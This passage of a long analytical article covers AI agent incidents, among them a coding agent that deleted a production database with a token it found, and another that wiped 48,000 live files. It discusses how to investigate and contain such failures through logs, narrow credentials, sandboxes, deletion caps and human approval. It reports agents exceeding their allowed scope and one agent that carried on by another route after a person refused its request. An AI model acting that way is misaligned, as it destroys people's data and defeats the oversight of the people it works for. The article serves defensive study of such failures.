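| Control | None | Partly, from a similar case or a rebuild |
| Limited exposure | None: the command deleted the whole production database | No |
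| Stop condition | None, and the deletion took nine seconds | No |
| Recorded result | Public accounts, but no complete log of the agent's session | Yes, if the log still exists |

A single case can still prove, without a control group, that a weakness exists. This one showed that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's API could not undo the deletion. But we can't estimate from one case how often an agent would send such a command, or how much more likely an agent is to send it than a person.

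The missing control matters more in Patil's main example, in which an agent restarts a slow service and a chain of outages follows. Patil recommends that companies model agents' actions as experiments instead of just logging them, and check afterwards whether the effects were proportionate to the stress the system could absorb. This would give companies a prediction and a record, but not a fair comparison, because a remediation agent acts only when something is already wrong. The same problem arises when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, who then die more often than the others. To separate the effects of the restart from those of the original fault, a company would have to withhold some restarts at random.

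One advantage of unplanned incidents over chaos experiments is that they can expose faults engineers have not thought of. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about reporting systems, which can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to specify them in advance. At PocketOS, an agent used a token meant for web addresses to delete a database, a fault that no test plan there is likely to have included.

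### Natural experiments

The best argument for learning from incidents is that scientists often learn from unplanned events. In a natural experiment, circumstances divide people into groups much as an experimenter would. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets, but only one had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. The physician John Snow found more than eight times as many deaths per house among the other company's customers. Because the neighbours were otherwise much alike, the water was the likely cause, though Snow could have learned very little from a single death.

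Railway may have the data for a natural experiment. Until the end of April 2026, users could undo deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its API. Railway could count how many mistaken deletions of each kind ended in permanent loss. API users may rely more on scripts and agents, so the two groups of users probably differ, and it would be better to compare API deletions before and after Railway extended the undo to them. Outsiders cannot make either comparison because they see only the customers who complain.

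The case of the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, apparently without an agent, is a rougher comparison. It cannot show whether agents make this mistake more often than people do, because nobody has published how many deletions agents and people each make.

### The records an investigator needs

Reconstructing an incident can also make it more informative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. It looks for three types of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. "Cognitive" here describes the agent's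 behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

At PocketOS, the powerful token was a contextual factor, and the guess that the deletion would affect only staging looks like an error of understanding. To confirm this, an investigator would need records of three kinds: activity logs, documentation of the agent and access to it, and information about its tools. Applied to the open questions about PocketOS, the list looks like this:

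| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What information did the agent have when it deleted the volume? | All its instructions, the user's messages and the replies from its tools |
| Why did it choose to delete something? | The reasoning text it produced before acting, and its earlier actions |
| How did it get the token, and what did the token allow? | The source of each credential and the access rules of each tool |
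| What did the volume contain? | The state of the hosting system before, during and after the command |
| Would the same agent do it again? | The exact model version, settings and surrounding software, with access to run them |

The reasoning text would be better evidence than the "confession" Crane received, because the agent produced it before anyone was angry. But Ezell and colleagues warn that such text does not always match the process that led to the action, so an investigator would still need to rerun the agent to test an explanation.

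These records describe the agent better than they describe the company around it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational records, such as records of the safeguards a company had documented, the risks it had assumed and who had to approve a change. At AWS, these could show who gave the engineer such a broad role and whether anyone had considered what Kiro would do with it. Without them, an investigation will tend to find faults in the agent and miss the latent conditions.

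The evidence may not last long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It had agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. A company will investigate a deleted database immediately, but it might not notice a duplicate payment until the log is gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an incident needs further study. They also note that companies are unsure how documenting an incident affects their legal liability, which can discourage them from reporting it fully.

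Even complete records may not show what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had all the logs and training details, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

### What incident registries can count

Collecting hundreds of incidents seems an obvious way to get more evidence than one can provide. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. Each record includes a supporting quotation from a source.

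| How the event became known | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that researchers reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 92 failures without an attacker, 87 (95%) caused harm. That percentage applies to reported failures, not to all mistakes agents make. A mistake that a permission check blocks rarely becomes news, and Kumar and colleagues warn that "controls that hold are seldom reported". For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how the controls performed. The registry also has no count of the agents in use or the tasks they completed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

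The selection of cases can make the registry's figures on autonomy misleading. Among generative AI systems that took an action, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants that act only when a user asks. But 76 of the 83 records on assistants came from researchers who had found or demonstrated a weakness, usually before it hurt anyone, compared with only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in all four records on assistants and in 13 of the 16 on fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may well increase the danger, but the difference between 8% and 54% mostly reflects how the cases became public.

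Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three quantities that a simple count mixes together. In simplified form,

reported incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Patil cites a 21% rise in reported AI incidents between 2024 and 2025. We cannot tell from this figure alone whether AI became safer or more dangerous. If the use of AI doubled and people reported the same share of incidents, the number of harmful incidents per use fell by about 40%, since 1.21 / 2 ≈ 0.6. If use stayed the same and journalists became twice as likely to cover an incident, the rate fell by the same amount.

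The share of harmful incidents that had no attacker depends on who collects the cases. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, it was 42% (34 of the 81 harmful records in which a generative AI system acted). Among the incidents with real harm that Wang and colleagues rebuilt for ROGUE-AI, it was 86%, but they had left out many events in which the harm did not follow from an action the agent chose. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. However, they also warn against calculating risks from the registry, which does little to help sell such products.

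### What 695 incidents add

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defined agents more broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants. From 3,754 records in two public databases, they selected 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an AI system and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, all of which occurred both when a user took part in each step and when the system led the work. The system was leading in 54 of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no time to prevent the damage. The deletion at PocketOS is one of their examples.

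They conclude that the way a company deploys an agent largely determines what people can see, stop and undo when it fails. This agrees with the idea that incidents expose weaknesses in organisations, but they could not test it by running the same agent under different arrangements. The databases do not record how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint before the harmful action, or whether anyone could reverse the result. A company could record all three for its own incidents.

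The study also relies on news reports. It presents Kiro's part in the AWS interruption as established, although the public evidence for it comes from unnamed sources. When many databases draw on the same news story, one claim can look like several independent confirmations.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the databases' coverage using incidents with "agent" in the title. One database had 20, the other 16, and only six were in both. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations, and their simplest formula gives 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53 incidents. The formula assumes that each database found its cases independently, but both rely on public reports. An outage that a company files internally as a restart is missing from both, so the true total could be far higher.

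### Near misses

Kumar and colleagues' registry contains just five failures that involved no attacker and did no recorded harm. Many more must happen inside companies, whenever an agent tries to delete the wrong thing and a permission check or an alert colleague prevents it. These near misses are especially useful because a company that studies only its disasters learns which defences failed but not which ones work.

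According to Sidhu and colleagues, no system for collecting near misses with AI is widely used, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has occurred. California's law on advanced AI models also covers some events that precede harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The deletion of a car rental database would not meet the California law's definition.

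Companies can act before the law requires them to. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making near misses easy to report and treating them as data about the health of the whole deployment. Automatic alarms would not be enough, because in a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

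A better reporting system would still not produce failure rates. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation and states that its reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of events. A sudden increase in reports from one team may mean its agents have got worse or its staff are more willing to report problems. A company can learn more by also counting the agent's attempted actions, including those its checks blocked.

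### Hindsight

Warning signs look clearer once people know how an event ended. It is now easy to list seven weaknesses behind the PocketOS deletion. But many other companies probably keep powerful tokens where an agent could read them and have never lost a database, so the same list would have been a poor way to predict which company would lose one next.

Evidence from before an incident protects well against hindsight bias. Earlier posts on Railway's forum show that people knew about some of the weaknesses before the PocketOS incident. An AWS employee called the company's outages "entirely foreseeable", but only after they had happened. An email from before December expressing the same worry would be much stronger evidence.

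Hindsight also encourages people to look for a single mistake. In ROGUE-AI's rebuilds, Wang and colleagues made one edit to each of 208 harmful sessions, at the first harmful step. The harm disappeared in 118. In the other 90, correcting that step was not enough, so a review that stopped there would have recommended a repair that did not work.

### The Swedish television season

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had let the agent into the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), on the news site Omni, stated the claim as fact in the headline and attributed it to Aftonbladet's sources only in the text. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim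 as disputed.

The broadcaster, TV4, first confirmed a technical breakdown and said it did not know whether AI was involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed the "human factor" and denied that an agent had acted independently. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that this did not rule out AI involvement altogether. On 19 October, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found that human error caused the deletion and that AI played no part.

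TV4 was investigating the loss of its own show, so its finding is not fully independent, but it is still better evidence than the claims of unnamed sources. The backup failed in either version of the story. The raw footage survived, but the team had to edit the whole season again and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. A company that read the first headline would have been right to check its backups, but banning agents from its servers would have been a response to something that did not happen.

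Outright reversals like this seem to be rare. Sources contradicted only this record and one other among those that Wang and colleagues checked for ROGUE-AI, although seven remained unconfirmed. But people learn that a report is false only if someone investigates and publishes the result, and a broadcaster with a missing show has more reason to do that than a company with a brief outage.

### Consent and blame

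The customers who came to collect their rental cars after the PocketOS deletion had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and most had probably never heard of PocketOS, Railway or Cursor. Calling the event an experiment can make their trouble sound justified by what was learned. It can also make the agent's developer sound like a researcher who happened to find a flaw.

Netflix did not ask each viewer before an experiment either. But it limited how many viewers were affected and how much harm was likely, it could stop the fault, and it was answerable to those viewers because they were its customers. An agent can harm people who have no such relationship with the company using it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that removed a gym member from a waiting list while exploring what the booking system would let it do. When its user asked it to undo this, it could not restore the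 member's place. The member, unlike the user, could not give the agent instructions and had no way to refuse.

The objection counts against using what people learn from the harm to justify it. People can still learn from the harm, just as investigators study plane crashes without anyone concluding that the crashes were acceptable. The objection is also not quite fair to Patil, who uses the comparison to argue for stricter control of agents.

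Another reason for reviews not to look for someone to punish is that an engineer who expects to lose a job over a broad token has a reason to hide it, and colleagues then cannot correct similar mistakes. Companies similarly fear for their reputations. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make them more willing to share incidents, but that holding anyone accountable will probably require government intervention. Aviation uses public inquiries alongside confidential reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how specialist teams investigate aviation incidents and publish detailed records.

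Blame-free review therefore works best as a protection for individuals who tell the truth about their mistakes. It need not protect a company from paying for its customers' losses. The agent has no career to lose, so it does not need the same protection. If reviewers do not ask why it used a token from outside its task, they lose information its maker needs to correct it.

Agent incidents often involve weaknesses that already existed, but that does not settle who is responsible. The harm at PocketOS required both the weaknesses and the agent's action. Under a related rule in English law, a careless driver who hits someone with unusually fragile bones is liable for the full injury, even if a healthier person would not have been seriously hurt. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can fix its access controls far more easily than a person can strengthen their bones, and a company that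 ignored a known weakness deserves part of the blame. But access tokens with overly broad permissions are so common that the maker of a coding agent can expect its product to encounter them.

It is more useful to ask what each party knew and could have changed. Railway knew about the danger and could have extended its undo to the API earlier. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere. The companies behind the agent could have done more to stop it from using credentials it found outside its task. The people waiting for their cars could not have prevented any of it. One company's failure does not excuse another's, although a court or an insurer might have to divide the cost between them.

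Whether the engineer or Kiro was to blame at AWS matters even less to outsiders. Amazon employed the engineer, made the agent and ran the service, so either way it was responsible to the customers who lost access.

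## Limiting how far an agent's error can spread

When Netflix's engineers make the bookmarks service fail for 1% of active users, they choose the fault and the people exposed to it. The damage occasionally spreads further than they planned, but they know where it starts. By contrast, nobody chooses the target of an agent's mistake. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment but deleted a production database because a token it found gave it access.

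How far an agent's error can spread depends on what the agent can do with the credentials it has and any others it might find. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in the agent's instructions removes none of these capabilities.

### A rough estimate of the loss

Four quantities determine how much an agent's error destroys:

loss = actions per second × seconds until stopped × loss per action × share that cannot be undone

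The estimate assumes a steady rate, and the loss cannot exceed what the agent can reach. The estimate also leaves out the disruption while people recover the data. PocketOS got its database back, so its permanent loss was small, but the rental companies still spent a weekend reconstructing bookings.

A case from September 2026 shows how much the factors matter. A developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the post, which has since disappeared. The other news accounts also seem to be based on the post, so the details rest on the developer's word.

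According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy parts of a program that analyses stock-option data, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repair tasks went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that point to another place on the disk, in this case to the live files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete.

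Rounded to 48,000 live files, the rate was about 466 a second. If none of them were recoverable, the loss was

466 × 103 × 1 × 1 ≈ 48,000 files

Now suppose that a person had noticed the problem and stopped the agent after five minutes. Multiplying 466 by 300 seconds gives about 140,000 files, but the agent had finished more than three minutes earlier, so the person would have saved nothing. Other responses would have done better:

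| Response | Live files lost for good |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 48,000 |
| A person stops the agent after five minutes | 48,000 |
| A program stops the agent after two seconds | about 930 |
| Nobody intervenes, but a separate backup restores 99% | 480 |
| The storage system allows 20 deletions an hour | at most 20 in the first hour |

With the cap, deleting all 48,000 files would take 100 days, which leaves plenty of time for someone to notice. But deleting only the 7,300 files that needed deleting would still take 15 days. A usable cap would have to distinguish live files from test files, which the agent failed to do.

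### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The standard advice is to give an agent only the access its task requires. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK also recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* suggests credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and a limit on permissions that still applies if someone later loosens the agent's own rules.

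Short credential lifetimes protect well against forgotten tokens. With a short lifetime, the token at PocketOS would probably have expired long before the agent found it. Short lifetimes do little to limit a fast mistake, though, because an agent deleting 466 files a second could delete about 420,000 before a 15-minute credential expired.

Narrow permissions help in both cases, but they tend to widen over time. AWS warns against granting more access whenever an agent runs into an error, because nobody removes the extra permissions later. Coding agents often start with all of their user's access anyway. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the cases with a known scope, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Yet agents often have good reasons to go outside the project, for instance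 to read a settings file or install a package.

AWS's *Appendix A* recommends separate permissions for agents and human users, and rates the risk of not having them as high. Kiro reportedly had its operator's permissions when it deleted a live environment at AWS, so AWS itself appears to have failed to maintain this separation.

### Separating production from test systems

Giving an agent a separate copy to work on is meant to make its mistakes harmless. AWS recommends running fault-injection experiments on agents outside production, in tightly limited environments. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* lets companies choose between a test environment shared by several teams, which catches new problems sooner, and a dedicated one, which limits the impact of exploratory tests.

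Either kind fails if it has a hidden connection to the live system. At Replit the connection was a shared database, and in the 48,000-file case it was the 614 junctions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another case, in which testing a safeguard caused the loss it was meant to prevent.

A folder called "test" is therefore weak evidence that an agent working in it is separated from the live files. It would be safer to run the agent under its own user account, with no permission to change those files. The agent could still have followed the junctions, but the operating system would have blocked the deletions. A company can check this barrier by logging in as the agent and trying to change a worthless file in production.

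Many coding tools offer a sandbox, which restricts the files a command can touch. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often blocked legitimate tests and builds while leaving the files inside them unprotected. When a command failed, some tools offered to run it again without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

### Delayed deletion and staged changes

Some limits make more of an agent's mistakes reversible rather than preventing them. Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour undo, keeps the data for a while, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time. In Zhong and colleagues' cases, most users noticed the harm at once, but about one in ten noticed only later. Also, not every destructive action is a deletion. Agents in these cases overwrote or otherwise damaged files (44%) more often than they deleted them (39%). The remaining 17% were leaks of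 passwords and other secrets, which no delay can reverse.

Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss. Backups that the agent could not reach would have prevented much of it. In the 48,000-file case, the developer's version history was on the same disk as the files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the agent had deleted the stored contents. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery where the same failure cannot destroy them.

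Staging goes further by holding back changes until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes apart from the original files and takes snapshots, so that the agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but the original files were still intact when the user reviewed the changes.

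The review then becomes the weak point. Almost any reviewer would be alarmed by a summary showing 48,000 deletions outside the test copy, but could easily miss one wrong line among several hundred changes. YoloFS also covers only files. A company could similarly hold an agent's emails in a drafts folder, but it can't hold back a message that a customer has already received.

### Caps on rate and quantity

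A cap on deletions should count files rather than commands. The French site Developpez reports in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* that the agent deleted the files with a cleanup script it had written itself, so a limit of 20 commands an hour might have counted all the deletions as one command. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem with filters that look for dangerous commands, because an agent can delete a file in countless ways. The storage system should enforce the cap, since it handles every deletion however the agent requests it. The cap should also cover all agents together, because 100 agents each allowed 20 deletions an hour could delete 2,000 files an hour.

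Even a well-placed cap would not have helped PocketOS, where a single deletion removed the entire database. *Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with this by weighting resources. Each one has a blast-radius value between 0 and 1, and an agent may use a resource only if

value of the resource ≤ agent's ceiling − budget already used

The system deducts each action from the agent's budget before the action takes place. An agent with a ceiling of 0.6 that has used 0.4 can touch nothing valued above 0.2, and it can never touch a production database valued at 1. If the agent hands work to another agent, the second can never have a larger blast radius than the first. The paper proves this mathematically, but the proof assumes that every action goes through the system and that the values are right. An agent could bypass the budget by using a token it found in an unrelated file, and a live folder assigned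 a test folder's value would have too little protection.

### Gradual rollout and automatic stops

The six agencies recommend giving agents more access and independence in stages, and taking some back after failures. It is easy to underestimate how much evidence each stage requires. Claude Code had completed ten repair tasks before the one that went wrong. Even if the tasks had been equally risky, ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The tasks also differed, and Jarmak argues that success with one class of action should not earn an agent more freedom with another.

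An agent can also make a large change in stages. The 614 junctions led to an average of about 79 live files each. If the agent had cleaned up one junction and then checked the live folder, it would have lost roughly 79 files instead of 48,000.

Agents, like chaos experiments, can have automatic stop conditions. In its scoping matrix for agents, AWS calls for automated containment of the most autonomous ones, which start work without a request. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also mentions alerts and ways to halt an agent. In the 48,000-file case, the expected size of the job would have been a good threshold. A program that stopped the agent after 8,000 deletions would have done so within about 15 seconds and saved at least 40,000 live files.

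But stopping an agent achieves less than stopping a chaos experiment. Netflix's bookmarks service starts responding again once Netflix removes the injected fault. Stopping an agent doesn't restore the files it deleted, and it can leave a change half-finished, which may be worse than finishing it or never starting it. Eliot recommends that chaos tools also be able to roll back an experiment, and this matters even more for agents.

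### Human approval

The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

People approve more agent actions than they should. In the experiment *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who judged each request individually approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task, or 40%. Participants who wrote rules in advance did worse overall. In the first randomised sample, they blocked a share of these actions that was 25 percentage points lower, though only 16 of the 94 people were in that group and the true difference could be from 10 to 40 points. They also approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that their rules referred back to them.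 This does not show that writing rules makes people careless, because the rules had already dealt with the other cases.

One decision may also cover thousands of actions. A developer asked to approve a cleanup script sees a reasonable request with no mention of the 614 junctions. If the developer had a 40% chance of approving it, there would be a 40% chance of losing all the files, not a loss of 40% of them.

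Referring more actions to a reviewer can make oversight less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day with one that refers 500, and argues that referring only some actions is safest because reviewers tire. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. A fresh reviewer who checks 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and recognises 90% of those will stop an average of 3.6 dangerous actions a day. A tired reviewer who checks all 500 and recognises 40% of the dangerous ones will stop an average of two. Choosing which 20 to refer is hard. When reviewers in the study labelled 125 actions by risk, their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

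*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants to refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a fuller handover when a person needs to change the details. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing in each request whether the action can be undone. One practitioner it interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, so a refusal protects a company only if it also blocks the other ways of doing the same thing.

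### Patil's resilience budget

Most of these limits stay the same during an outage, but Patil's resilience budget would change with the condition of the system. It builds on the error budget, which is the amount of failure a company has agreed to tolerate. A service with 10 million requests a month and a target of 99.9% success has an error budget of 10,000 failed requests. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up that budget. At five times the rate that would make it last 30 days, the budget runs out in six, and Patil would then consider the resilience budget close to zero, even if the processors were idle.

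In the VentureBeat article, Patil calculates the budget from four signals:

- **Burn rate.** This has the most influence, because it measures how close the service is to breaking its target.
- **Trend in slow responses.** Patil looks at the time within which 99% of requests finish. If it has been rising for 40 minutes, that is a worse sign than a steady value at the same level.
- **Load on shared resources.** An example is the database connection pool that was 87% full.
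- **Users' behaviour.** Fewer completed sessions or purchases can reveal trouble before the servers' own measurements do.

Every chaos experiment and agent action draws on one budget, and a shared ledger records how much each uses. Without the ledger, two teams could run experiments on the same database that are safe separately but overload it together. If the budget falls below a fixed minimum, an agent has to wait or call a person. A person also decides when the signals are unclear.

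Patil's restart example shows how this could work. Suppose the shared pool has 1,000 connections and is 87% full, leaving 130 free. If restarting the slow service makes 200 waiting programs reconnect at once, they will need 70 more connections than are free. An agent that checked the budget would hold off on the restart. If another team had reserved 50 connections for an experiment, only 80 would be available. The agent might then restart the servers in five groups, pausing after each, so that only about 40 programs reconnect at a time.

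The calculation is easy because it takes the figure of 200 as given. Patil gives no method for predicting how much of the budget an action will use, and no formula for combining the four signals. Patil also warns that language models plan bad chaos experiments when their map of a company's services is out of date. The same outdated map would give the ledger wrong estimates of how much budget each action uses.

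A more basic problem with the floor is that the budget is lowest when a service is already in trouble, so a strict floor would switch off a remediation agent in many of the situations it exists for. This may be right when the agent would attempt a restart that could bring down other services, but it prolongs the outage when a small, reversible repair would have ended it.

The budget can also miss permanent losses, because it measures stress on the system. PocketOS's database could have been healthy when the agent deleted it, and the 48,000 files put no noticeable load on any shared service, so all four signals might have been fine in both cases. The weights in *Bounded Agents* suit such losses better, because an important database keeps its high value even when the system is under little stress.

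Patil developed the model through research with engineers at companies including Intuit and GPTZero, but has published no trial of it. *What AI Systems Taught Us About the Limits of Chaos Engineering* (Patil, 2026) offers reasoning and sample code for a related method, but no measurements. The labels in the sample code are reversed, so a search system that still performs well after losing 30% of its index is labelled "fragile".

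A company could test the budget with little risk. For a few months it would only record when the budget would have stopped an agent from acting, and engineers would check whether the action did harm. If the results looked promising, the company could then enforce the budget in a random half of cases and compare the length and severity of outages between the two halves. It would need to count the outages that lasted longer because an agent had to wait, as well as those the budget prevented.

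### What limits cost in usefulness

One objection to strict limits is that an agent that may delete only 20 files an hour and must ask about everything else is not worth having. This objection is strong because agents often need broad access for the jobs in which their failures are worst. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rates nearly 60% of reported coding-agent incidents as high or critical in severity. The share was 65% for bug fixing and 68% for setup and configuration, both of which require extensive access to a computer's files. People are more likely to report serious incidents, so these figures do not measure the risk of an ordinary task, but they suggest that a company would lose a good deal of useful work by keeping agents away from dangerous jobs.

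The six agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Many companies already use agents for much more than that and are unlikely to stop. Neither the agencies nor AWS reports how much harm each measure prevents, so it is hard to know where to begin. AWS lists 150 practices and rates the risk of neglecting 90 of them as high.

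Some limits, however, make agents more useful, because people can leave them to work unsupervised. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, which can offer a fully automatic mode because a sandbox limits the damage it can do. On 112 routine tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, and that those using it interrupted their users less. The researchers were testing their own system, and routine file work is the easiest case for it, but the result shows that tighter control does not always mean more interruptions.

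It therefore makes sense to set limits according to what an action can destroy. The agent in the 48,000-file case could have had permission to delete any file in the test copy but no live files. It would have finished its job at full speed, with only some error messages when it reached the junctions.

Actions that nobody can undo are harder to limit without delaying legitimate ones. Suppose a shop's agent normally pays 50 refunds a day, averaging $20 each. A daily cap of $2,000 is twice what the agent usually needs, and it would limit the loss from a runaway error to $2,000 a day. During a large product recall, the cap would also delay refunds owed to customers until an employee raised it. The shop has to decide how many such delays it will accept and who may raise the cap.

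## Game days and the measurement of an organisation's readiness

A daily cap limits how much a shop's refund agent can overpay, but somebody still has to notice the overpayments, stop the agent and correct the accounts. A game day, a scheduled exercise in which staff respond to a staged failure, might show whether the shop's staff would manage this, which testing the software won't. Amazon and Google were running large game days long before companies used AI agents.

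### Amazon's staged disasters

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed Amazon's game days in the early 2000s. Robbins first warned the whole company that, for example, a data centre would fail. Staff usually had a few months to prepare but did not know which data centre would fail or exactly when. The organisers then cut the power to a real data centre and let people follow their normal procedures. For one exercise, Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute script of a fire, and the organisers phoned the operations staff with updates, posing as people who worked in the building.

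Some exercises also knocked out the monitoring tools that should have alerted staff to the failure. Testing the tools while the data centre had power would not have revealed this weakness. Other weaknesses appeared only during recovery. At organisations that Robbins later advised, engineers who needed to install software on 1,000 new machines discovered that their installation system could not handle so many.

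### Google's earthquake

Google's equivalent is an annual exercise called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT. By 2012 it ran round the clock for three or four days and involved hundreds of engineers. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, explained in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) that the organisers break live systems and also stop important people from helping. One exercise imagined an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers shut down a data centre in the area and disconnected the headquarters. Many of the problems that followed there, and in a separate exercise with a long power cut, concerned people and procedures:

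| What staff needed to do | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Send alerts to engineers in other offices | The change depended on a system that the "earthquake" had disabled |
| Approve internal requests | The approval system worked, but the approvers were all in Mountain View, and only they could name replacements |
| Join an emergency phone call | In the first exercise, one person found the instructions. In the next, more than 100 did, but the line held only 40 |
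| Buy diesel for a data centre's generators | Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card |

One exercise is not enough, as the phone call shows. Nobody could discover that the line held only 40 callers until more than 40 people had found the instructions. A drill could have exposed a similar weakness at Railway, which took a long time to tell PocketOS that its database was recoverable.

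DiRT has also caused accidental outages and cost Google some revenue. To limit the damage, experts from several teams review each test beforehand, every test needs a plan for reversing it, and staff in a command centre monitor all the tests in progress. Engineers can exempt a service that they already know would fail a test, which spares users an outage that would teach the engineers nothing new, but Google still counts the service as having failed.

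Staff also need a way to tell staged problems from real ones. One DiRT exercise disabled the system that sends alerts to engineers' pagers. When the organisers reversed the test, thousands of delayed alerts arrived at once, and nobody could tell which were real.

Robbins and Krishnan described programmes they had run themselves, and neither compared Amazon's or Google's outages with those of similar companies that held no exercises. Their evidence that game days find specific weaknesses is stronger, because a company can repair a weakness and stage the failure again. Google did this with failures that had caused serious trouble two or three years earlier, and its staff resolved them easily.

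The engineer John Allspaw, who ran game days at Etsy, argued on the blog Kitchen Soap (2011) that game days build confidence but don't really put people under the mental load of trying to understand an unfamiliar failure. Organisers can stage only failures they have thought of. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy, a real disaster, had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

Allspaw's doubt matters even more for agents, because their errors can be harder to notice than a power failure at a data centre. If an agent makes a plausible payment to the wrong person, staff first have to realise that something is wrong. An agent drill should therefore leave them to discover the mistake themselves.

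### A game day for a refund agent

AWS advises companies that use agents to hold game days every quarter in production-like environments, so that staff can practise using their written procedures and alerts under time pressure. It also warns about failures in which every system looks healthy but the outcome is wrong, and duplicate refunds are one example. The following exercise is an illustration, and both the shop and the results are invented.

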